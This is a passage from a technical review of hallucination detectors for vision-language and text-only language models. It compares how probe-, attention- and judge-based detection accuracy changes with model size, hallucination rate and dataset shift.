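| Probe on last hidden state | 0.952 → 0.960 | 0.971 → 0.976 | 0.763 → 0.749 |
| DHCP | 0.938 → 0.940 | 0.939 → 0.954 | 0.728 → 0.724 |

On the yes/no benchmarks, POPE and AMBER, nine of the ten scores rise. On M-HalDetect, two rise and three fall. On COCO captions, only Role-Break improves.

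Role-Break's gain on captions is also uncertain because, at 0.0096, it is smaller than the standard deviation over the three data splits (0.0114 for the 7B version and 0.0099 for the 13B version). When Wang and colleagues reran the same detector for another experiment, the gain was only 0.006 (from 0.931 to 0.937).

Their ablations give the claim better support. They trained linear classifiers on three simpler attention measures, computed separately for each head: the share of attention on the image, the largest share of that attention on any one patch, and how far the head's attention is from uniform. All three scored higher at 13B on all four benchmarks, by 0.004 to 0.022. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because the measures overlap and use the same data, but their agreement is hard to dismiss.

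The improvement disappears on the two description benchmarks when the classifier uses attention shares averaged over the heads in each layer. AUROC fell from 0.827 to 0.820 on COCO captions and from 0.780 to 0.776 on M-HalDetect. The gains with separate heads may occur because individual heads are more informative in the larger model, or because the classifier has 1,600 heads to choose from instead of 1,024. Training on a random 1,024 of the 13B version's heads would help to separate these explanations.

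Giving a detector more inputs does not always improve it. A linear classifier on attention head outputs scored 0.922 on captions at 7B and 0.921 at 13B, even though its input grew from 131,072 to 204,800 numbers. MetaToken and DHCP, which also keep the heads separate, both scored lower on captions at 13B than at 7B.

### More inputs for the same training data

The detectors grew, but the number of labeled images stayed the same. DHCP's input increased from 589,824 to 921,600 attention weights, so its first layer grew from 75.5 million weights to about 118 million. Overfitting would explain why DHCP had the largest drop among the trained detectors.

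The hidden-state probe grows less, from 4,097 to 5,121 parameters, and its score drops less. This drop may have more to do with the layer Wang and colleagues used, which was the last hidden state in both versions. If that layer is more specialised in choosing the next word at 13B, the score could fall even if an earlier layer contains as much information about hallucination as it does in the smaller version.

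To compare model sizes fairly, researchers would need to choose the best layer for each model on separate validation images, use enough labels to train both detectors well, and report how accuracy changes with the amount of training data. If the larger model's detector scored lower but was still improving as labels were added, that would suggest it had too little training data.

### Segmentation-based attention entropy

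Song and colleagues use about the middle 40% of the model's layers, which means layers 11 to 22 in the 7B version and 13 to 28 in the 13B version.

Their score combines two ideas: that attention to the image should be high when the model names a real object, and that it should be concentrated on one kind of thing. A separate segmentation model first divides the picture into semantic classes such as "wall" or "dog". For each attention head, the method adds up the attention on all image tokens in a class c and divides it by the head's total attention to the image. This gives a share p(c) for each class. The segmentation-based attention entropy (SAE) is

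SAE = −[1 / log(number of classes)] × Σ p(c)·log p(c).

It is 0 if all the attention is on one class and 1 if the classes receive equal shares. The score for the head is

R = M × (1 − SAE),

where M is the share of the head's attention that goes to the image. The detector averages R over the chosen layers and all heads, and a low value suggests a hallucination.

Suppose the segmentation model divides the kitchen picture into a counter, plates and cutlery. At "knife", a head puts 80% of its image attention on the cutlery and 10% on each of the other classes, so SAE is 0.58. At "fork", it puts 40% on the cutlery and 30% on each of the others, so SAE is 0.99. If 20% of the head's attention goes to the image in both cases, R is 0.084 for "knife" and 0.002 for "fork".

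Grouping patches into classes solves a problem with ordinary attention entropy. If a picture shows five dogs, attention spread over all five is evidence that the word "dog" is correct, but counting each patch separately makes that attention look scattered. The method would still miss the error if the model mistook a spoon for a fork, because its attention would be concentrated on the cutlery.

The entropy adds little to detection. SVAR, which measures only the amount of attention to the image, is 0.017 behind Song and colleagues' score at 7B and 0.010 behind at 13B. This is consistent with Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, who found that the spread of attention barely correlates with whether an answer is correct. Song and colleagues do not compare their score with token position, which scored above 0.8 on both versions in Chen and colleagues' tests.

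Song and colleagues also use SAE to change the model's attention during captioning, by pushing scattered heads towards patches that many heads respond to. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.9% to 24.2% at 7B and from 44.3% to 23.8% at 13B. But recall, the share of objects actually in the image that the captions named, also fell. It dropped from 78.1% to 68.2% at 7B and further at 13B, from 77.6% to 64.8%.

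### How a lower error rate moves AUPRC

The two versions write different captions. In Chen and colleagues' data, 25.1% of the 7B version's object mentions are hallucinated, compared with 22.8% of the 13B version's. AUPRC falls from the 7B to the 13B version for all seven detectors and for token position, including the three detectors whose AUROC rises. For example, the AUROC of contextual lens rises by 0.030, but its AUPRC falls from 0.555 to 0.536.

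The change in the share of hallucinations accounts for much of this. At any threshold,

precision / (1 − precision) = [share / (1 − share)] × [recall / false alarm rate],

where "share" is the share of mentions that are hallucinated and "false alarm rate" is the share of faithful mentions that the detector flags. Going from 25.1% to 22.8% multiplies the right-hand side by 0.88, even if the detector is exactly as good as before. A precision of 0.547 would then become 0.516. Token position had an AUPRC of 0.547 at 7B and 0.509 at 13B, so the lower error rate explains most of its fall. The same calculation predicts 0.524 for contextual lens. Its actual 0.536 is higher, in line with the gain in AUROC.

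Song and colleagues count real objects as the positive class, which reverses the effect. With the larger model, their score's AUROC falls from 0.766 to 0.757, but its AUPRC rises from 0.882 to 0.889 because a higher share of the objects the model names are real, which makes real objects easier to find. A reader who looked only at AUPRC could conclude that detection gets harder with size from Chen and colleagues' results, but easier from Song and colleagues'.

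A detector's AUROC depends on which hallucinations a model makes, though not on their share of the data. If the larger model stops making the errors that are easiest to detect, AUROC can fall even if the model's internal signals are just as informative. AUROC can also rise with no change in the signals if the errors that disappear are the hardest to detect. Comparing detectors on each model's own captions cannot separate these effects from a change in the signals.

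### Comparisons that keep the text fixed

M-HalDetect avoids this problem because its labels belong to descriptions that InstructBLIP wrote, so both LLaVA versions must have processed the same text with the same labels. AUPRC can therefore also be compared between them. It rises from 0.757 to 0.764 for Role-Break and from 0.719 to 0.724 for VIB-Probe, but falls from 0.588 to 0.561 for the hidden-state probe and from 0.687 to 0.669 for MetaToken.

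Different captions therefore cannot fully explain why some detectors do worse at 13B. The hidden-state probe loses more AUROC on this fixed text (0.014) than on LLaVA's own captions (0.008). But Role-Break's standard deviation on M-HalDetect is also 0.011 to 0.014, and if the other detectors vary as much, none of these changes is clearly larger than chance. Size still has no general effect when the text is held constant.

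The yes/no benchmarks use forced answers, so they also keep the text fixed. The 13B version answers slightly more questions correctly (87.5% against 86.4% on POPE, and 84.4% against 83.5% on AMBER), so a forced wrong answer conflicts with the model's own answer a little more often. This alone could explain the gains in detector accuracy on these benchmarks.

Reversing the answers that Role-Break flags is a better test because it uses answers the models chose themselves. On POPE, this cut the error rate by about a fifth for both the 7B and 13B versions (from 12.5% to 9.7% at 13B). On AMBER, it cut the error rate by 47% at 7B and 56% at 13B (from 15.6% to 6.8% at 13B). The AMBER result is some evidence that the larger model's errors are easier to catch, though only for yes/no questions.

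The verify probes also keep the text fixed. For every object named in a caption, the reading model gets the picture and a question such as "Is at least one fork visible in this image?" The probe takes the hidden state from which the model would answer and subtracts the hidden state for the same question without the picture. It does this at five layers spread across roughly the middle half of the model. A small neural network for each layer estimates the probability of a hallucination, and the final score is the average of these estimates across the five layers and three training runs.

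The developer trained both probes on the same 202,000 image-noun pairs and tested them on another 7,548. All the pairs come from captions generated by the 7B version. The 13B probe therefore detects another model's hallucinations, which may be easier if the larger model would not have made the same mistakes.

| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 7B model's own yes/no answer | 0.718 |
| 13B model's own yes/no answer | 0.740 |
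| 7B probe during captioning | 0.781 |
| 122B model's judgement | 0.826 |
| 7B verify probe | 0.876 |
| 13B verify probe | 0.883 |

In the first, second and fourth rows, which use only output probabilities, a larger model gives a better detector, although the unnamed 122B model may differ from LLaVA in much more than size. The gain from 7B to 13B is about three times as large for the model's own answer (0.022) as for the verify probe (0.007). The 7B model's hidden states evidently contain information about the picture that its answer doesn't use, so a probe can make up for much of the smaller model's weakness.

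Both verify probes beat the 122B judge, but the comparison favours the probes. They were trained on over 200,000 examples with COCO labels, and their developer tested them on the same kind of labels. They could therefore have learned which objects annotators tend to miss and which nouns the 7B version often hallucinates. If the judge had no such training, it would be penalised whenever it correctly detected an object that the annotators had overlooked.

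The cards also give a "within-word" AUROC, which appears to compare real and hallucinated mentions of the same noun. On this measure the judge scores 0.930, the 7B probe 0.937 and the 13B probe 0.940. The probes' lead is small, which suggests that knowledge about particular nouns explains part of their advantage in average precision. The scores are still high, and an object's position in the caption cannot explain them, because the question does not include the caption. An independent test would make these results much more useful.

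### How often larger models err

In LLaVA-1.5, model size affects the hallucination rate less than token selection and caption length do. Song and colleagues found a hallucinated object in 47.9% of the 7B version's captions and 44.3% of the 13B version's when both always picked the most probable token. Sampling tokens instead raised the rates to 56.0% and 54.0%. Limiting the 7B version's captions to 64 tokens lowered its rate to 21.3%.

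*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of model sizes but studies a different error, the mirage, in which a model answers as though the picture supported the question when it does not. The test has 1,000 questions about material ranging from chest X-rays to documents and video frames. Each question appears with the right image, a blank image, an unrelated image from the same field and an image from another field. A language model uses captions of the images given to the tested model to decide whether each answer is a mirage.

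Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL gave fewer mirage answers, meaning answers without visual support. In cases without a valid image, the rate fell from 45.0% at 7B to 38.6% at 32B and 28.1% at 72B. The true rates are probably lower, because human annotators confirmed only about 60% of the mirages that the judge found in a sample.

Differences between model families are at least as large. Idefics3-8B had a rate of 88.2%, almost twice that of the similarly sized Qwen model, and Gemma-3-12B had a rate of 60.3%. Training also matters more than size here. Ahmed and colleagues trained the Qwen models to decline questions that the picture could not answer. This lowered the rates to an average of 9.4% at 7B, 10.5% at 32B and 10.1% at 72B, so the larger models no longer had an advantage. However, the trained 7B models also declined 14.8% of questions that came with the right picture, up from 2.6%.

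These rates are closer to the gray-image test by Chen and colleagues, since both measure what a model produces from the text alone. They do not show how often a 72B model invents objects when it describes a real image. If larger models also make fewer of these text-driven errors in captions, a greater share of their remaining hallucinations would come from misreading the image. Scores based on internal signals had no clear advantage over output probabilities in those cases, so detection could become harder as models improve.

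The LLaVA-1.5 comparisons cannot test this properly, because the larger version is less than twice the size of the smaller one and has the same image encoder. The 122B judge extends the size range only for output probabilities. The 32B and 72B results from Ahmed and colleagues measure errors rather than how well a detector finds them.

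## Detector accuracy in text-only models over a wider range of sizes

Researchers have tested detectors on text-only language models with 3 million to 70 billion parameters, a far wider range of sizes than the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 cover. These models also hallucinate, by getting facts wrong or adding claims that a source document doesn't support, and probes can use their hidden states to detect this in the same way.

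Model size could affect detector accuracy in two ways. A larger model writing the text might make errors that are easier or harder to detect, and a larger model reading the text might have internal signals that separate true from false text more clearly. When a detector uses the internal signals of the model that wrote the text, changing that model's size could produce both effects at once.

### Do larger models make errors that are harder to detect?

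Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) concluded in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* that larger models hallucinate less but that their remaining hallucinations are harder to detect. The researchers trained their own models on facts from a knowledge graph to know exactly which facts the models had seen. A knowledge graph is a database in which each entry has a subject, a predicate and an object, which might be "Mona Lisa", "painted by" and "Leonardo da Vinci". After training, a model received a subject and a predicate and had to supply the object. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects that the training data listed for that pair.

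The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting vocabulary embeddings. Even when the training data covered only 1% of the graph, the largest and longest-trained model hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen.

For each model, Hron and colleagues sampled five answers per question and trained detectors to find the wrong ones. The weaker detector was a linear classifier on the model's hidden states. The stronger detector was a copy of the whole model with all its weights fine-tuned. The stronger detectors had a lower AUPRC for larger models, even though the detectors were also larger.

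AUPRC depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated, as the LLaVA-1.5 results showed, and that share varies much more here. Hron and colleagues prefer AUPRC to accuracy because they believe it doesn't depend on this share. If a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 5% of correct answers, 94% of the answers it flags are hallucinated when half of the model's answers are, but only 46% when 5% are.

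They acknowledge in their limitations section that the different hallucination rates strongly affected the detectors, and that they did not try to correct for this. The low AUPRC is a problem for someone who has to check the alarms, but it is not good evidence that hallucinations leave a weaker trace in larger models. Testing every detector on the same share of hallucinated answers would have separated the effect of the hallucination rate from any change in the trace.

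### Wrong answers from a dataset

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) seems to contradict this conclusion. It tested probes on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that AUROC generally rose with size. Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of an answer, with a strong penalty on large weights. The table shows AUROCs at the best layer for the instruction-tuned versions of two model families.

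| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.969 |

The increase has a few dips, including one on HaluEval from the 8B to the 70B Llama, although Lee and colleagues describe it as monotonic. In the Qwen2.5 family, nearly all the improvement occurs by 14B. Picking the best layer could slightly favour larger models because they have more layers, but this doesn't explain the trend. The scores rise just as much when Lee and colleagues choose five layers using only the training data and average the probes from those layers. On TruthfulQA, that method scores 0.917 at 1.5B and 0.970 at 32B.

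In this test, each dataset supplies both true and hallucinated answers, so every model processes the same text instead of writing its own. Lee and colleagues therefore varied only the size of the reading model, while Hron and colleagues varied the size of the generating and reading models together, so the two results can both be true.

A larger reading model may do better here because it knows more. If it would have answered a question correctly, a wrong answer from the dataset conflicts with what it has computed, as a forced answer does in VLM tests. This would fit the results for Qwen2.5, which improved most on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

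A small experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how poorly results on supplied answers can carry over to a model's own errors. They computed the direction

δ = μ(hallucinated) − μ(true),

where each μ is the average hidden state for that kind of answer. On supplied TruthfulQA answers, this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.815 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They then had the instruction-tuned version answer 817 TruthfulQA questions itself, and it got 370 wrong. On these answers, the direction learned from supplied answers scored 0.477, no better than guessing. The direction that separated the model's own right and wrong answers was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of −0.095.

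The high scores in the table do not measure how well a probe would detect errors that a 32B or 70B model made itself. A new probe trained on such a model's own answers might still work well.

### Errors that the models made themselves

Other studies of models' own errors give little evidence that these errors get harder to detect as models get larger. If they did, the difference between supplied errors and a model's own errors could explain the whole conflict.

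In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 500 trivia questions and marked each answer against the reference. They trained linear probes on hidden states from just before the answer and from its first few tokens. For comparison, they also scored each answer by the probability the model gave its words. The table shows AUROCs for both methods, using the best token and layer for each probe.

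| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
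| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The four Pythia models provide the cleanest comparison because they share a design and training data. Output confidence gets better at detecting the models' own errors with each increase in size, from 0.575 to 0.761. The probe improves up to 1.4 billion parameters and then gets worse.

Roy and colleagues conclude that models below about 400 million parameters have no reliable signal for a probe to use. But their probe on GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, scores slightly higher than the probes on both 7B models. With only 500 questions, these AUROCs have margins of error of roughly 0.05 to 0.09, and choosing the best token and layer can inflate the scores. The data are consistent with weak detection in very small models but can't establish a threshold.

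The drop at 6.9 billion parameters may be due to a lack of training data. Each probe had about 400 training examples, and Roy and colleagues first compressed the hidden states to between 97 and 184 numbers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a simpler probe on trivia questions and needed 2,560 examples to match the accuracy they got from about 48,500.

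Output confidence beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap was 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the paper's abstract gives it as 0.157. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) also found that hidden states add little to an already strong detector. Adding them to a detector that combined several kinds of information from the model's output raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

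Roy and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by moving the hidden state along the probe's direction just before the model answered. They tested six strengths on each of the seven models, and none of the wrong answers became correct. The direction may be correlated with errors without causing them, or a change at one layer and one token may be too limited to fix them.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe uses the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They trained it on trivia and applied it to other questions, such as which country won a given Olympic event. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the strongest and most consistent signal, and probes for the larger models needed fewer training examples. However, the models also differ in family and training, so size may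 not be the only reason.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B. A linear probe predicted whether the most common of a model's five answers to a math problem would be correct. On the MATH benchmark, the probe's AUROC was almost the same for the 1.5B model (0.838) and the 7B model (0.845). On competition problems from AIME, it was higher for the 7B model (0.765) than for the 1.5B model (0.712).

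*HalluScan* (2026) found the opposite trend, with average AUROC falling from 0.582 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.503 for Qwen2.5-3B. But this average includes several detection methods, at least one of which did worse than guessing overall, so the drop is weak evidence about how any single good detector changes with model size.

*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports AUPRC, the measure Hron and colleagues used. Its detector, ConFactCheck, checks a model's text for inconsistencies about key facts and doesn't use hidden states. The detector's AUPRC was similar for three sizes of Phi-3, whose hallucination rates did not fall steadily with size. We would expect this if a falling hallucination rate caused much of the decline in Hron and colleagues' study. The evidence is weak, though, because the detector barely did better than guessing on some questions. For the smallest model, AUPRC was 0.69 on a dataset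 where 65% of answers were hallucinated, so guessing would have scored 0.65.

The distinction between models' own errors and supplied errors therefore explains why Lee and colleagues' results do not contradict those of Hron and colleagues, and why probes can score above 0.95 on supplied answers. It cannot explain the decline that Hron and colleagues found, because detectors of models' own errors do not generally get worse with size. The change in the hallucination rate is a more likely cause. Hron and colleagues' task may also matter, since their models had to memorise facts that appeared only once in each pass through the data, while ordinary training text repeats many facts.

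### How large does the reading model need to be?

A detector can also run the finished text through a different model from the one that generated it. This is useful if the generating model is closed or too large to run again, and it lets researchers vary the size of the second model while testing on the same errors.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven reading models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on RAGTruth. This benchmark contains answers, summaries and descriptions that six language models wrote from source material, and human annotators marked the unsupported parts. Each reading model processed the source and the generated text, and the detector used measurements of the reading model's internal signals, mainly how much each attention head attended to the source.

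The AUROCs ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837, although the largest reading model was 18 times the size of the smallest. AUROC rose by about 0.02 from the 2B to the 9B Gemma-2 model, and by about 0.01 from the 0.5B to the 7B Qwen2.5 model. In the LLaMA-3 family, the 3B model scored higher than the 8B model (0.822 versus 0.819). This difference of 0.003 is well within what chance could produce on about 2,300 test answers, though Singh and colleagues emphasize it.

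The study may understate the effect of size because its detectors share some inputs. Each detector uses a score from the same outside hallucination detector, the answer's length, and the answer's word overlap with the source. These inputs are equally good whichever model reads the text, so they narrow the differences in accuracy between model sizes. Singh and colleagues report that attention features account for over 88% of the feature importance in one of their classifiers. But there are hundreds of attention features and only one outside score, so we can't tell from that figure how much accuracy would fall without the outside score.

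The paper's results for each generating model, including three sizes of Llama-2, can't be used to study the effect of generator size. The processed data did not record which model wrote each answer, so Singh and colleagues divided the test answers into artificial groups of 377.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) avoided the problem of shared inputs. They averaged the hidden states of a middle layer over all the tokens of an answer, compressed the result to 512 numbers and trained a logistic regression on it. They trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers and tested on another 2,700. For comparison, they also asked each reading model directly whether any part of the answer lacked support in the source.

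| Reading model | Probe AUROC | Direct question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.888 | 0.418 |

From the 3B to the 14B Qwen model, the probe's score rises by 0.015, while the score from asking the model directly rises by 0.067. The smaller model's hidden states contain much of the information that the model fails to use when asked for a judgement. The verify probes for LLaVA-1.5 showed the same pattern.

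Rathmayr and colleagues used one probe for all six generating models, and leaving a generator out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. But the probe's F1 score was only about 0.40 for the two generators that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers, compared with 0.763 over all six. Most of this drop follows from the lower hallucination rate. A detector that catches 81% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 19% of the others has an F1 of 0.75 when 34.9% of answers are hallucinated, as in the full test set, but an F1 of 0.46 when 10% are.

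*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) tested whether an outside model can do as well as the generating model, which the studies above did not. Gupta and Buscaldi used classifiers to find the first token of each hallucinated passage in answers written by Mistral-7B, based on hidden states from either Mistral-7B or the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. The best classifier had an AUPRC of 0.242 with SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 with Mistral's. These scores can be compared directly because the test text is the same, and both are far above the 0.005 expected from guessing.

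The result is fragile because the test contained only 57 hallucinated passages and each classifier was trained once. Two simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's hidden states (0.172 against 0.130, and 0.205 against 0.193). The evidence supports the conclusion that a smaller outside model can detect a model's errors nearly as well as the model itself can, but not that it is better.

Gupta and Buscaldi found a larger advantage when the outside model was slightly bigger than the generator. Classifiers for text generated by SmolLM2-1.7B reached an AUPRC of 0.471 with hidden states from Gemma-2-2B and 0.362 with SmolLM2's own. A model's internal signals are therefore not always best for finding its errors.

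Increasing model size to 70B also made little difference to detector accuracy in another monitoring task, identifying conversations in which much is at stake. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.887 with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 with Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 with Llama-3.3-70B.

### Which results could apply to images?

The results on reading models are the most likely to carry over to VLMs. In RAGTruth, the reading model receives the answer along with a document that contains the evidence. Someone checking a caption could similarly give a small VLM the picture and the caption. If the text results hold for VLMs, a trained probe would be only slightly more accurate on a much larger VLM. The tests of LLaVA-1.5 on fixed text are consistent with this, but they cover only two sizes.

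The text-only models in these studies receive every word of the document, whereas a VLM's language model receives only what the image encoder passes on. If the encoder loses the detail that distinguishes a spoon from a fork, a larger language model cannot recover it. A VLM with a better encoder might then improve detection much more than the text results suggest, even if its language model is no larger.

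The results on generating models are less likely to apply to object hallucinations. Hron and colleagues studied facts that a model had to remember from training, and the trivia questions also test memory. Object hallucinations concern what is in a picture, such as whether there is a fork on the counter. A larger model may know more about kitchens without being better at recognising what is in a particular one, so there is no strong reason to expect its errors to follow the same trend. The possible threshold at 400 million parameters also has little practical relevance, since HALP's probe already scored above 0.90 on a VLM with 2.2 billion.

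The difference between a model's own errors and supplied ones matters for VLMs too, but it may be less extreme than in Lee and colleagues' experiment, since Role-Break was trained on forced yes/no answers and still corrected some of the answers that VLMs chose themselves. Captions leave a model much more freedom than yes/no questions, so a probe meant for captions should be trained on hallucinations that VLMs wrote themselves. A comparison of model sizes should also test the probe on such hallucinations.

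## What the detectors offer someone who monitors outputs

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Suppose someone monitors 1,000 object mentions with a detector that catches 80% of the hallucinated ones and wrongly flags 20% of the faithful ones. The illustrative figures below show the effect of replacing the VLM with one that hallucinates a quarter as often.

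| Hallucinated mentions | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Missed hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 |

The detector is equally good in both rows. With the better VLM, a reviewer has 230 alarms to check instead of 320, but about five in six of the 230 are false.

The detector's probabilities also become wrong. A logistic regression learns from its training data how common hallucinations are, so a change in their share calls for a correction to its odds:

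new odds = old odds × [new share / (1 − new share)] / [old share / (1 − old share)].

When the share of hallucinated mentions falls from 20% to 5%, the formula multiplies the odds of hallucination by 0.21, so a mention with a probability of 0.50 should get 0.17. The formula assumes that hallucinated and faithful mentions produce the same internal signals as before and that only their proportions change. This may be roughly true if the same reading model checks text from a new generating model. If the reading model changes, its hidden states change too, and the probe needs retraining.

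The correction doesn't change how the detector ranks the mentions, so the user also has to choose a new threshold. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that made half of the alarms correct again would catch 17 of the 50 hallucinations. Missing the other 33 may be acceptable in captions of holiday photographs, but not in captions that someone relies on to cross a street.

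The share of hallucinations also depends on the pictures. Chen and colleagues found that VLMs tend to hallucinate more on Objects365 than on COCO. The share also depends on whether the detector scores whole answers or single words. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) presents SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about pictures, many of which were chosen to provoke errors. Five VLMs wrote most of the answers, and people wrote 1,600 with deliberate mistakes. In the English training data, 74.7% of the answers contain at least one passage that an annotator marked as hallucinated, according to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), but most individual words are correct. A threshold that suits whole answers would therefore not suit single words.

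Mickus and colleagues also tested recalibration, which meant choosing a new threshold for a detector that used LLaVA-NeXT's internal signals to classify each token. The detector's F1 score was only about 0.2, largely because it flagged correct tokens. Choosing a new threshold on answers from people, or from any of the four other VLMs, raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.08. Choosing it on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers lowered F1 by about 0.01, even on those answers. Recalibration can help, but the user should check the new threshold on separate labeled examples.

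### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Changing a detector's threshold does not help if its scores no longer separate true from false text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in text-only models. The researchers trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth, using Llama-2-7B's internal signals, and then tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short texts. The detectors included SAPLMA, an earlier classifier for hidden states, and ReDeEP, which combines attention to the source text with a measure of how much the model draws on its stored knowledge.

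| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

Much of the accuracy on RAGTruth came from a shortcut, which was to recognize the task that produced the answer. The benchmark mixes three tasks, and Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712. A probe on the hidden states can easily follow this rule, since a logistic regression identified the data-to-text task without error. Within single tasks, the logistic regression detected hallucinations with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.69. Rathmayr et al. and Singh et al. also pooled the three tasks, so their RAGTruth scores may partly reflect the same shortcut.

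Tests on VLMs show smaller losses. Wen and colleagues compared DHCP with their own detector, CADMP, on yes/no questions about objects from POPE and from Pascal VOC, another collection of labeled photographs. CADMP uses shifts in attention between layers and the change in the answer's probability when the most attended part of the picture is hidden. The table compares detectors tested on the dataset they were trained on with detectors tested on the other one.

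| Model and test set | DHCP, same dataset | DHCP, other dataset | CADMP, same dataset | CADMP, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VOC | 0.922 | 0.778 | 0.949 | 0.867 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VOC | 0.912 | 0.731 | 0.921 | 0.876 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B, VOC | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.928 | 0.826 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | 0.607 | 0.659 | 0.814 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE | 0.747 | 0.712 | 0.825 | 0.744 |
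| InternVL-2.5-4B, POPE | 0.722 | 0.718 | 0.811 | 0.755 |

CADMP's accuracy drops by 0.05 to 0.10 in every row. DHCP's drops by up to 0.18 on VOC but little on POPE, where it was lower to begin with. Both stay well above chance as long as the questions are about objects. When Wen and colleagues applied the POPE-trained detectors for Qwen2.5-VL to AMBER's questions about relations, CADMP scored 0.664 and DHCP 0.504.

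Changing only the photographs may do less harm. *MHSA* (2026) uses a detector to help correct yes/no answers. For InternVL2-8B, the corrected answers to questions about Objects365 had an F1 score of 90.6% after training on COCO and 90.7% after training on Objects365. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores were 89.5% and 91.5%. These scores measure the corrected answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the detector.

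In the VIB-Probe paper, Zhang and colleagues report good transfer from the popular version of POPE to other yes/no benchmarks and to descriptions. They credit the bottleneck with filtering out dataset-specific patterns. They tested this transfer only on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Detectors that don't use internal signals can also lose accuracy when the benchmark changes. *UHP Detection* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only a VLM's outputs. Training and testing it on different benchmarks lowered all 18 reported scores, by between 0.1 and 15 points.

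None of these tests applies a probe trained on COCO captions to captions of unfamiliar pictures, which is the situation many people monitoring outputs would face. Anyone who wants to use such a probe should first label a sample of captions from their own application.

### Probes compared with outside judges

An alternative to a probe is a judge, a second VLM that receives the picture and the finished text and marks the errors. Teams in the 2026 SHROOM-Visions competition used both methods on SHEEP, so the two can be compared. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of 27 teams.

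Each system estimated the probability that each character in an answer belonged to a hallucinated passage. One score is the correlation between these estimates and the share of annotators who marked each character as hallucinated. Another is overlap, the number of characters marked by both the system and the annotators divided by the number marked by either. The best systems averaged 0.58 for correlation and 0.51 for overlap over four languages.

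Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, tried both judges and probes. Their committee of five judges marked a character as hallucinated if at least two judges did. Their probes used hidden states from Qwen3-VL while it processed the finished answer. These are averages over the four languages on a labeled test set:

| Detector | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
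| Committee of five judges | 0.505 | 0.449 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-4, fine-tuned) | 0.474 | 0.426 |
| Weakest single judge (Mistral-Small, fine-tuned) | 0.421 | 0.379 |
| Best probe on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.446 | 0.416 |
| Best probe on Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.440 | 0.410 |

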